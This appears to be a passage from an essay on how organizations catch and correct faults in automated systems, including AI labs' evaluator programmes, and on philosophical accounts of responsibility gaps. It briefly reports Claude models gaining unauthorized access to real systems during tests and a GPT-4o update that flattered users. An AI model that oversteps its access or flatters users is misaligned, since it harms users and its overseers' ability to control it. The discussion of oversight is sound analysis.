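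Suppose a nurse called Rosa notices the fault. The hospital's incident form has boxes for falls and wrong medicines but none for software, so she phones the computer help desk, where a technician confirms that the program is running. If her report reaches a committee instead, the doctors on it may think the computer staff should handle the fault, while the computer staff think only doctors may change a clinical alarm. Even if the committee decides to act, only the manufacturer can alter the program, and its next update is thirteen weeks away. By then the alarm will have missed 39 patients. The committee could have prevented most of these misses by telling nurses that afternoon to check lactate themselves.

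How much an organization gains from repairing a link depends on which link it repairs. Suppose hospital staff notice 90 per cent of faults and report 50 per cent of those, the committee decides on 20 per cent of the reports, and 90 per cent of its decisions take effect in time. The hospital then corrects about 8 per cent of its faults in time. If a campaign persuaded staff to report 90 per cent of the faults they noticed, the figure would rise to about 15 per cent. If the committee instead decided on 90 per cent of the reports, it would rise to about 36 per cent with no extra reports.

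All four links held at the Michigan hospital in April 2020. The sepsis program treated Covid patients' fevers as signs of bacterial infection. It raised so many false alerts that the committee governing the hospital's clinical AI switched it off (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*). This fault was easier to notice than Rosa's because too many alarms annoy everyone.

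Different channels are strongest at different links:

| Channel | Link it mainly repairs | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator override | Changing the machine's behaviour | The operator does not notice the error or has too little time |
| Authority to stop work | Getting a decision | People fear the cost of stopping, or defer to a superior |
| Incident reporting | Reporting | People fear punishment, or nobody acts on the reports |
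| Independent review with a veto | Getting a decision | Reviewers lack information or depend on those they review |
| Rollback of software | Changing the machine's behaviour | The harm is already done, or the old version is also faulty |
| Protected disclosure outside | Reporting, when the inside route fails | The law covers too few people, or the outside body has no power |

### Overriding the machine

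An operator with an override can change what the system does without anyone else's approval, but to correct an error she has to notice it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

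People are sometimes better at resisting a program's errors. At a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, a technical fault caused a program to show staff some incorrect risk scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the program's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. A plausible explanation is that staff had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records, whereas the radiologists had only the image that the AI had supposedly read. If so, an override works best when the person using it has information the machine lacks.

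The number of overrides is a poor measure of control. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed studies in which clinicians dismissed between 49 and 96 per cent of warnings. Many of those warnings were irrelevant, so dismissing them was often sensible. But a clinician who has dismissed many irrelevant warnings may dismiss the next one without reading it.

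In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask. Green argues that the policies therefore legitimize faulty algorithms and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility onto front-line staff. Green proposes requiring agencies to show that oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. This is reasonable where trials are possible, though a trial on alert volunteers would overstate how well tired staff perform.

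The EU's AI Act partly reflects this research. Providers of high-risk systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware that people tend to rely on them too much, disregard or reverse their output, and interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. The hospital, like the ambulance service, would have to appoint trained overseers, give them enough authority, and suspend a system it had reason to think dangerous. A sepsis alarm would probably count as AI in a regulated product, in which case these duties start in August 2028 instead of December 2027. They would not have helped Rosa much, because the alarm failed to ring and stopping it would not have changed that.

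### Stopping the work

Authority to stop work goes further than an override because it lets a member halt an entire operation without persuading her manager. In 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed eleven workers. A rule issued three years later requires American offshore operators to give everyone on a rig, including contractors, the authority to stop work that poses an imminent danger.

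AI companies sometimes stop work too. According to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*, three of Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during evaluations that Anthropic reported on 30 July 2026. The company paused its external cybersecurity tests and resumed them with new controls, which it described on 31 August. Because the pause came after the models had gained access, it could only prevent a repeat.

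A formal right to refuse may not be enough when a superior gives the order. Hofling and colleagues (1966), in *An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships*, had an unknown "doctor" telephone 22 nurses and order twice the maximum dose printed on a drug's label. Twenty-one set out to give it before an observer stopped them. Rank and Jacobson (1977), in *Hospital Nurses' Compliance with Medication Overdose Orders*, repeated the experiment with a familiar drug and let the nurses talk to colleagues. Only two of 18 were ready to comply. Because Rank and Jacobson changed several things at once, and a decade had passed, we cannot tell how much difference the chance to consult made, but a hospital can easily provide it.

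Airlines have tried to train crews to speak up. In December 1978, a United Airlines jet circled near Portland, Oregon, while its captain dealt with a landing-gear problem. The other crew members mentioned the fuel but did not get the captain to grasp how little remained. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. United and other airlines then introduced training now called crew resource management, which teaches junior crew to state concerns plainly and captains to invite them.

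Salas, Burke and colleagues (2001), in *Team Training in the Skies*, reviewed 58 evaluations of such training. Crews generally liked it, and it often improved their attitudes and behaviour in simulators, but there was too little evidence to say whether it prevented accidents. Accidents are so rare that an airline could train every crew for years and still not detect an effect. Results in hospitals are also mixed. When Raemer, Kolbe and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned practising anaesthetists to a workshop on speaking up, those who took it did not challenge colleagues significantly more often in a simulated operation than those who did not.

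### Reports that someone can put together

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low their clearance allowed them to fly. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake near the same mountain and narrowly missed it. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn pilots at TWA.

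The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 in response to such failures. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send reports to NASA, which, unlike the FAA, has no power to punish them. NASA removes names before sharing what it learns. Someone who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence, though this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA has received more than two million reports.

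That total shows that people will use a channel they trust, but not how many crashes the channel has prevented. NASA also warns that voluntary reports cannot show how common a problem is, because a rise may mean only that more people are reporting it. The system repairs the second link very well, but it leaves the third to others, because NASA can alert the FAA or an airline and cannot order either to change anything.

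Hospitals could copy the arrangement for alarms like Rosa's. Whoever received the reports could then spot a pattern across hospitals, as the sorting company could across its ambulance services.

### Reviewers who can say no

In January 2003, seventeen years after the loss of *Challenger*, a piece of foam hit the shuttle *Columbia*'s wing at launch. Engineers asked for photographs of the wing in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. The shuttle broke apart on its return, killing all seven people on board. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the engineers again had to prove that the situation was unsafe. It recommended an independent technical authority that would control safety requirements and any exceptions to them. Headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or costs.

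Someone with a veto must approve a risky step before it happens, so silence no longer counts as approval. But reviewers can veto only what they know about, and they are less independent if the people they review set their pay.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, after Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA had kept concerns within the company. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilots. The FAA approves the employees whom large manufacturers choose to represent it. Neither the manufacturer nor the FAA may forbid these employees to talk to the other, and a supervisor who interferes with their work can be fined. The Act also extended whistleblower protection to manufacturers' staff.

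In February 2024, an expert panel required by the Act found that Boeing had made it harder to retaliate against these employees, but that managers could still affect their pay and layoff ranking. That gives the employees a reason to hesitate before calling the FAA, even though they have a legal right to do so.

AI developers have their own review bodies. OpenAI announced in 2024 that a safety committee of its board could delay a model's launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI shelved the launch of a model called Astra after it failed the company's safety tests, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. So a bad test result can stop a launch at OpenAI, at least when the result is clear.

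### Going back to the old version

OpenAI also withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, after releasing it in April 2025. Users had found that the new version flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company launched it anyway because its measurements and a trial with users looked good. Three days after the launch, it began restoring the previous version, and the restoration took about a day.

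The testers had noticed and reported a real problem, but decision-makers gave more weight to quantitative results than to the testers' unease, much as they had with the engineers' observations before *Challenger*. After complaints changed the decision, the rollback changed the model's behavior, but it couldn't undo what users had already done on the model's advice.

Rolling back can also make matters worse. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed new code on seven of its eight servers. The eighth still had an old function that began sending unwanted orders when the market opened. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before trading began, but nobody treated them as alarms. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven correct servers,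 which caused all eight to send unwanted orders. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Staff are likely to need rollback when they least understand the fault, so a firm that wants to rely on it has to practise it.

### Telling someone outside

Someone whose managers will not listen may go to a regulator or the press, but this is risky at AI companies because almost everything she knows may be confidential. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, forbids developers of the most powerful models from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk" to the authorities or to a manager with power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and report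 to their directors at least quarterly.

The monthly updates are a good idea because people who never hear back tend to stop reporting. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety incidents, so a salesperson who overheard something alarming would have to rely on more general laws. A catastrophic risk must also involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. A warning that a medical chatbot was harming patients one at a time would probably not qualify unless the developer was also breaking the Act.

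The EU's protection is broader. Since 2 August 2026, its general whistleblower directive has covered people, including contractors and former staff, who report breaches of the AI Act. Employers with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. A worker can also go straight to the authorities, and can go public if they fail to act in time or if the danger to the public is imminent. However, the directive protects reports of legal breaches, and many worrying decisions about AI are legal.

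Companies had made their own promises before these laws applied. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in its 2025 versions, let staff report breaches of the policy anonymously to the officer in charge of it, with a route to the board if the report concerned that officer. It also ruled out agreements that would stop employees from publicly raising safety concerns. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework allowed any employee to report possible violations under the company's policy for raising concerns. These channels deal with departures from a company's own rules, so they are less useful to someone who thinks the rules are too weak.

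Two people who resigned in the autumn of 2026 held a similar view. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left in September, writing that neither company was acting responsibly. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon criticized researchers for seeing the hazards clearly but carrying on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop, though Coxon did not call the companies' safety work fake. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct about the danger. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best but said it had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe.

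If Coxon is right, the failure is in the third link, and a better hotline would not fix it. Everyone with authority may already have heard the warning and decided that stopping alone would achieve nothing. Only a decision that also binds competitors, such as a law or an agreement between companies, could change that.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October and said that the company's culture was broken. In an essay in *The Atlantic*, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), Robinson argued that OpenAI works by trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as its systems become more capable. This is an objection to relying on the fourth link after a failure has happened. Correcting a flattering chatbot within days may be acceptable, but later correction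 doesn't help when the first failure is irreversible. Robinson recommended the layered backups and slow planning used for nuclear power plants.

OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving the live monitoring of its models. According to Constantin, it also said it was keeping its models from becoming more capable than it could safely manage. The Astra launch was shelved the same week, which gives that reply some support. Bot Mutiny also mentions reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, though nobody has reported a connection with Robinson's departure. Even if the dismissals were justified, colleagues who did not know the details might become more careful about whom they talked to.

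Resignations are weak evidence of how often channels fail, because people whose warnings succeeded have less reason to leave and write an essay about it. They are better evidence of what the people who left could not change from inside.

### Outsiders with a desk inside

Companies have long let outsiders test their models. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI described giving early versions of its o3 model to government institutes and independent laboratories before release. But testing a nearly finished model reveals little about how the company trained it or what its staff worry about.

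In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators access like that of employees, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise. Anthropic announced in October that it had begun with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it explains that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it lets outsiders examine the evidence and share their conclusions. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, the company named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The terms for METR at Anthropic and Apollo at OpenAI differ:

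| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people with access; first assessment took eleven weeks | Six people for four months |
| Subject of the work | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, and the risks | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control |
| Talking to staff | About fifteen interviews in the first assessment | Pre-approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else |
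| Company's power over reports | No veto, but it can require redactions | It can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Evaluator's protection | It can disclose that redactions affected its findings | It can explain how redactions limit its conclusions |

Both companies therefore keep some control over what the public learns. At Anthropic, redactions must fit categories agreed beforehand, but Anthropic decides what fits them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication.

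The first results show that outside evaluators who have seen private evidence can publicly question a company's judgment about safety. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

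In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR states that it could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers, which is a legitimate reason but one that readers cannot check. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, based on a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had reported no important redactions beyond those noted in the text. The two reports dealt with different questions, but deeper access may well produce more evidence that companies want to hide.

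Under OpenAI's rules, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that if OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

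An employee who is not on the approved list and wants to warn Apollo must therefore expect OpenAI to find out before she can say much. By contrast, pilots can report to NASA without the FAA learning their names, which is a large part of why they report. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards for such programmes exist yet (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

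By early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, was complaining publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's full scope as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterization, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). Apollo had announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it would look at training, evaluations and the use of models inside OpenAI. Whoever is right about the agreement, outsiders heard of the dispute during the pilot because Apollo had insisted on being free to describe the limits of its work.

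Embedded evaluators can help notice and report problems, and they may influence a decision by making a bad one embarrassing, but they cannot stop a training run or a launch. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not, because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it and some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. Anthropic compares the evaluators with the examiners who work inside banks. The comparison overstates the evaluators' power, since a bank cannot dismiss its examiners and a regulator can act on what they find. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

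## Which level matters for responsibility

An outside evaluator can know a lot about an AI system without having to answer for what it does, while an executive may have to answer for a system she barely understands. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same problem with an autonomous weapon. Its programmers know its limits but do not feel responsible for its use, because they assume military commanders will take care of that. The commanders accept that using it is their decision, but they overestimate what it can do because they lack training.

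Suppose the weapon mistakes shovels for rifles at dusk, and one evening it kills a farmer. Tracing requires at least one person who understands the weapon and also understands that she is answerable for it. The programmers all understand the weapon but not that they are answerable for it, while the commanders know they are answerable but don't understand the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that nobody satisfies tracing, so there is a responsibility gap.

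Their definition makes this less certain, because it only requires someone to be *in a position* to understand. A programmer could have guessed that people would blame her for keeping quiet about the shovels, and a commander could have asked her about the weapon's faults. But an opportunity to find out can be too slight to count. A general might easily miss a note about shovels among all the other things to consider before using such a weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a list of these by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, which includes the weapon's accuracy, the possible presence of civilians, whether staff could switch it off immediately and whether the enemy could take it over.

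If the gap is real, we can look for blame in individual people, in the system made up of the weapon and its users, or in the army as an organization. Philosophers disagree about which level matters, and the answer arguably depends on why we are asking.

### Only persons deserve blame

1. Responsibility, in the sense that matters for blame, belongs only to those who can deserve blame.
2. Only individual persons can deserve blame.
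3. Therefore the individual level decides who is responsible.

Miller's account of joint responsibility fits this argument because it needs no group agent. Kirk Ludwig's *Responsibility Magnets and Shelters in Institutional Action* (2025) also fits, since it treats an institution as the agents who fill its roles. If none of the programmers, commanders or officials was at fault, the farmer's death was a terrible accident.

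People often object that this leaves too little blame for serious harms. List, who believes that groups can be responsible, admits that this objection proves nothing, because it may simply be an unfortunate fact about morality that some harms get too little blame. List's better objection is to the second premise. None of the three conditions for responsibility that he takes from Pettit requires a human body or conscious feelings, and an organization may meet them all.

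An individualist can reply by appealing to List's own view that group agents have no conscious experience and do not matter in themselves, and so should have rights only where this serves beings who do matter. On that view, unfairly blaming an army wrongs at most the people in it, whereas blaming a person for something she did not do wrongs her. It is hard to see what it means for something to *deserve* blame if undeserved blame could not wrong it. List could answer that a verdict can be accurate or inaccurate whether or not it hurts anyone. That seems right, but it makes blaming an army more like a finding of fault than like the resentment we feel towards a person.

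### The system determines the outcome

1. Responsibility for an outcome lies with whatever determined it.
2. In a sociotechnical system, the people, machines and rules determine the outcome together, and there may be nothing any one member can do to change it.
3. Therefore the system level decides who or what is responsible.

Hanson comes closest to this view, holding that responsibility lies with whoever or whatever carried out the act. The cable car case supports the second premise, since nobody's button could slow the car down.

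The first premise is much weaker. A falling tree can determine whether a farmer lives, but it has none of what Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call moral control. Levy might reply that some systems respond to reasons as richly as a person does. But then we would be blaming the system for how it handled those reasons, and determining the outcome would not be enough for blame.

The defender would do better to talk about repair than about blame. To know what to repair, we have to study the whole system, because even a perfectly attentive attendant cannot stop a car whose wire has burned out.

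### Only a group agent has both control and fitness for blame

1. An agent is to blame for an outcome only if it controlled that outcome and is fit to be held responsible.
2. In some organized systems, no member had enough control, and the system of people and machines is not itself fit to be held responsible.
3. A group agent can control what its members and machines do, and can judge whether it is right.
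4. Therefore, in these systems, the group agent's level decides who is to blame.

Pettit and List defend the third premise against the objection that a group does nothing without its members, so any blame it deserves must really be theirs. List compares this to blaming a person's muscles for what she does with them. Muscles are not agents, but List argues that the comparison would hold even if they were. If another agent took over the work of her cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement, the person would still be the one who acted. A group's action therefore need not be any member's action. Members can still be to blame for their part, just as we would also blame an agent in her cerebellum that knowingly helped her commit a murder.

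Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think philosophers turn to group responsibility too early. They distinguish operators, who carry out an organization's work, from enablers, such as its safety officers. In their example, a machine injures a factory worker because the safety officers and facility managers failed to put crucial safety measures in place. The operators have an excuse, but the enablers are indirectly to blame. For the same reason, before we blame the army, we should ask who decided how much training the commanders would get.

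Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also criticize the philosopher David Copp's argument that if every member has an excuse and someone still seems to be to blame, the organization must be a moral agent. They reply that an organization that cannot respond to moral reasons is exempt from blame, however strongly we feel that someone should be blamed. They are right that our need for a culprit does not make an organization a moral agent. But Pettit can avoid this mistake by checking whether the army meets the conditions for responsibility before asking whether anyone else is to blame.

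The argument does not cover every case. In the Tempe crash, the operator had working brakes and was fit for blame, so the second premise was false of her, even though Uber may also have been to blame.

### It depends on what we want to do

1. Blaming requires someone fit for blame, compensating requires someone able to pay, and redesigning requires someone with the power to change the system.
2. In a single case, these may be at different levels.
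3. Therefore no single level decides for every purpose.

The army can compensate the farmer's family even if it did nothing wrong, and engineers can correct the weapon's software even if they are not to blame for the fault. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) further supports this view by dividing the responsibility gap into four, all of which the weapon could produce.

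| Gap | What goes wrong | Who could help to close it |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Nobody knew about the shovels and also expected to answer for the weapon | A commander whom the programmers have trained, or the army if it is a group agent |
| Moral accountability | The commander cannot explain to the family why the weapon fired | Engineers who make its behaviour understandable to her |
| Public accountability | The defence ministry cannot explain the attack to parliament, because a contractor keeps the software secret | The ministry, by demanding access in its contracts |
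| Active responsibility | The programmers think that preventing misuse is somebody else's job | The programmers themselves, with help from their managers |

The gaps have different causes. Some are much older than machine learning, since large bureaucracies could produce them without computers, but automation can make them worse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe how public agencies used to give caseworkers considerable discretion, much of which has now passed to software engineers and data analysts, whom citizens rarely meet. In some American states, private contractors could not or would not explain why their systems had made mistakes about welfare benefits.

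Even a single gap may need more than one remedy. Active responsibility can fail because people do not know their duties, as when a manager sincerely believes that her users' privacy is not her concern. It can also fail because people know their duties but cannot live up to them, as when a soldier understands the law of war but gives in to pressure from his superiors. Explaining the rules might help the manager but would do little for the soldier. Blaming the army after an unlawful attack would not immediately help either of them, but it might persuade the army to treat its soldiers differently.

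One could object that the argument from purposes avoids the question, because parents who ask who is to blame for their son's death do not want to hear who has the largest budget. Also, if the army's job is to pay and the engineers' job is to repair, each may leave the rest to the other. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recognize this danger. They insist that closing one responsibility gap often requires attention to the others, and criticize "solutionism", the belief that new technical or legal tools are enough. A defender of the argument can also answer the parents directly with the tests for blame. But the argument cannot supply those tests, so it does not replace the dispute between individualists and defenders of group agents.

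It may also be reasonable to leave a culpability gap open. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller point out that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and that society accepts this. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable, but reply that people still disagree about what counts as reasonable care for AI. Until we agree on that standard, we cannot use it to decide which gaps to accept.

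### Could an army understand what none of its soldiers does?

If the programmers and the commanders all belong to the army, its members together have both kinds of understanding that tracing requires. The army still cannot satisfy the condition as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven state it, because they require a *human* agent. We could change the condition to allow group agents, but we would then have to decide whether an organization satisfies it when some members have one kind of understanding and others have the other.

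In *Who Knows?*, Kallestrup argues that a group can know things its members may not know. People do talk this way, as in Hormio's example of saying that a government knew about a threat. But if pieces of knowledge scattered among members were enough, we would have to say that the army understood the danger and its own answerability even though this understanding could not affect any decision. That would make the requirements for tracing too easy to meet.

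*The free will of corporations (and other collectives)* (Hess, 2014) sets a more useful standard. If members notice that a company's new practice is harming the environment but take no outward action, they have discovered the harm but the company has not. But the company can discover it without any one person putting everything together. It may collect records of the damage, and different members may respond to different costs until the practice changes, without any of them intending this result.

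In the army, technicians might record the weapon's errors, planners might avoid the hours with the most errors, and lawyers might prepare to answer for any deaths. The army would then act much as a well-informed person would. On Pettit's account, this would not make the army fit for blame, because nobody had asked those in authority to judge whether using the weapon at dusk was wrong. The hospital's handling of the painkiller likewise did not make it fit for praise. Pettit seems right about blame, but the looser process Hess describes may be enough for tracking, which concerns only how the system behaves.

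So the organization does have to join the two pieces. The simplest way is to teach the commanders what the programmers know, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven recommend. A single commander would then satisfy their tracing condition, and we would not need to ask whether the army understood anything. A group's understanding matters more when a system is too complicated for any one person to understand.

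Failing to combine what different people know may be blameworthy. De Haan argues in *Collective culpable ignorance* that it can be unfair to expect any individual to have avoided her ignorance, but fair to expect several people to have avoided theirs together. If a short meeting between the programmers and the commanders would have revealed the problem with shovels, their ignorance may not excuse them as a group. This could be true even if the programmers worked for a contractor and did not form a group agent with the commanders.

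### Whose reasons are a group's?

Tracking also depends on which reasons count. Veluwenkamp (2022) argues that a system must track normative reasons, not the motivating reasons people act on. If the commander sees the farmer on a screen and mistakes his shovel for a rifle, a weapon that perfectly tracked her motivating reasons would kill him.

Veluwenkamp then argues that the framework, as its proponents first defended it, is committed to "agent-relative" reasons, which belong to some people and not to others. That my mother is lonely may give me a special reason to visit her. That a visit would make someone happy is an "agent-neutral" reason, which anyone could have. The argument runs as follows:

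1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. Tracking plays an important part in identifying that person.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, tracking cannot play this part.
4. Therefore the account is incompatible with the view that all reasons are agent-neutral.

A weapon that always minimized casualties would illustrate the third premise, because it would respond to a reason that the commander, the programmer and the farmer all share.

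Veluwenkamp sees three possible solutions. We could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, but then we would have to reject classical utilitarianism and many related theories. We could make tracking concern motivating reasons, which always belong to someone, but then guidance control would no longer support it, because guidance control concerns normative reasons. Veluwenkamp prefers the third solution, which is to rely on tracing alone, but nobody in the weapon case satisfies tracing.

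If groups can be agents, the reasons a system tracks may belong to a group. An army that has signed a treaty against attacks at dusk has a reason not to attack then that a passer-by does not have, and a soldier has this reason only through her role. A weapon that stopped firing at dusk because of the treaty would therefore be tracking the army's reason, and we could identify the army as one of those in control. The treaty still provides an agent-relative reason, so this does not refute Veluwenkamp's argument, but it does mean that the agent need not be an individual.

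A group's reasons can also conflict with those of its members. In an example from *Collective Reasons and Agent-Relativity* (Dietz 2021), you and I are about to save two strangers when I learn that my child is in danger somewhere else. I can't do both. Dietz thinks I ought to save my child but the two of us, as a group, ought to save the strangers, because my special reason to save my child is not a reason for the group.

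One might object that a member's reasons are also reasons for the group, so the group should let me go. Dietz responds by changing the case so that the two strangers are *your* children. If my reasons count for the group, yours do too, and they outweigh mine. The group still ought to carry out the rescue, and I still ought to leave. My conflict also doesn't cancel the group's reason to save the two people. We would plainly have reason to save them if the only alternative were for us to spend the day playing checkers.

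This complicates any complaint about member-only responsiveness. If a lifeboat's software prevents the boat from turning back for one crew member's child while ten strangers are drowning, the software fails to respond to a strong reason she has, but it may be doing what the rescue service ought to do. At the level crossing, by contrast, the danger to motorists was a reason for the railway as well as the signaller, so the railway could not defend the barrier by saying that the reason was only the signaller's.

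### Enlarging the mechanism or enlarging the agent

Guidance control has two parts, an agent and the mechanism she acts from. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven enlarge the mechanism to include machines and other people, but leave a human being to answer for it. Hess enlarges the agent. On this account, a corporation acts freely, and is morally responsible, when it acts from its own reasons-responsive mechanisms. This is the most direct way to carry guidance control over to groups, since the agent that answers for the mechanism is also the one that acts from it. (A person can adopt a theory of extended agency as well, but neither approach depends on one.)

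Group agency works better than tracing when an organization is at fault but its members have good excuses. Hess or Pettit could blame the organization, whereas tracing would leave no one responsible. But tracing makes it harder to blame the organization merely because it is convenient, since we have to look for a person who understood the system or should have.

Ownership is difficult on both approaches. For Hess, a belief that outsiders impose on a company against its own commitments is not really the company's, much as a belief implanted by hypnosis is not really a person's. This account explains what makes a mechanism the company's own. Tracing avoids Collins and de Haan's objection that a company could escape responsibility by refusing to see itself as open to blame, because it is enough for the company to be *in a position* to see this. If we extend tracing to group agents, we should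 keep the phrase "in a position".

When the members of a chain have no common organization, tracking and tracing have a clear advantage over group agency. We can still ask whether the program that sorted ambulance calls responded to the danger from strokes, and whether anyone along the chain understood both the program and their own answerability. Group agency gives us no one to blame until the companies organize. Blame in practice also seems to weaken as organizations become more divided. In *Ambiguous Actorhood* (Knight and Goldstein 2026), people who judged corporate wrongdoing blamed the main company less when its structure was more fragmented. They did not shift that blame to its subsidiaries or suppliers, which also received less. This gives a company that fears blame a reason to divide itself up, though it does not show that the parts deserved less blame.

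Machines raise fewer difficulties for tracking than for group agency, since a machine can be part of a mechanism whether or not it is an agent. Ferreira (2020), in *Technology-Mediated Communication As Co-Production Between Humans and Machines*, applies criteria from Collins that require a group's members to commit to following its procedure. A program probably cannot commit to anything, but Ferreira also allows us to treat it as one of the group's resources and judge only what the people and the program achieve together. For example, GPT-2, an early language model, wrote a story about unicorns with four horns. A person who knows what a unicorn is would notice the mistake, so she and the program could produce a better story than the program would alone. The same reasoning helps with the weapon only if someone sees the shovel in time to stop the attack.

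For designers, tracking and tracing are more useful, at least when the system is mainly a machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give them three things to work on:

- **The machine.** A robot that cares for patients should respond more readily to signs of distress than one that works in a shop.
- **Its surroundings.** If a self-driving car cannot deal safely with cyclists, a city can give it a separate lane.
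- **The people and institutions around it.** Drivers may need new training and licences before they can take over from a car when it asks them to.

They add that designers should make it reasonably easy for users to check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do. A commander who could try the weapon on a test range at dusk would have a real chance to discover the problem.

Group agency is more useful to people who design organizations, because it implies that they should give members a way to put moral questions to those in charge. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks combine the two approaches by treating the way an organization fits its members' roles together as a form of meaningful human control. In the army, the programmers' job could include reporting every known fault to the officer who authorizes attacks. Her job could include reading those reports before she gives an order, knowing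 she will have to answer for it.
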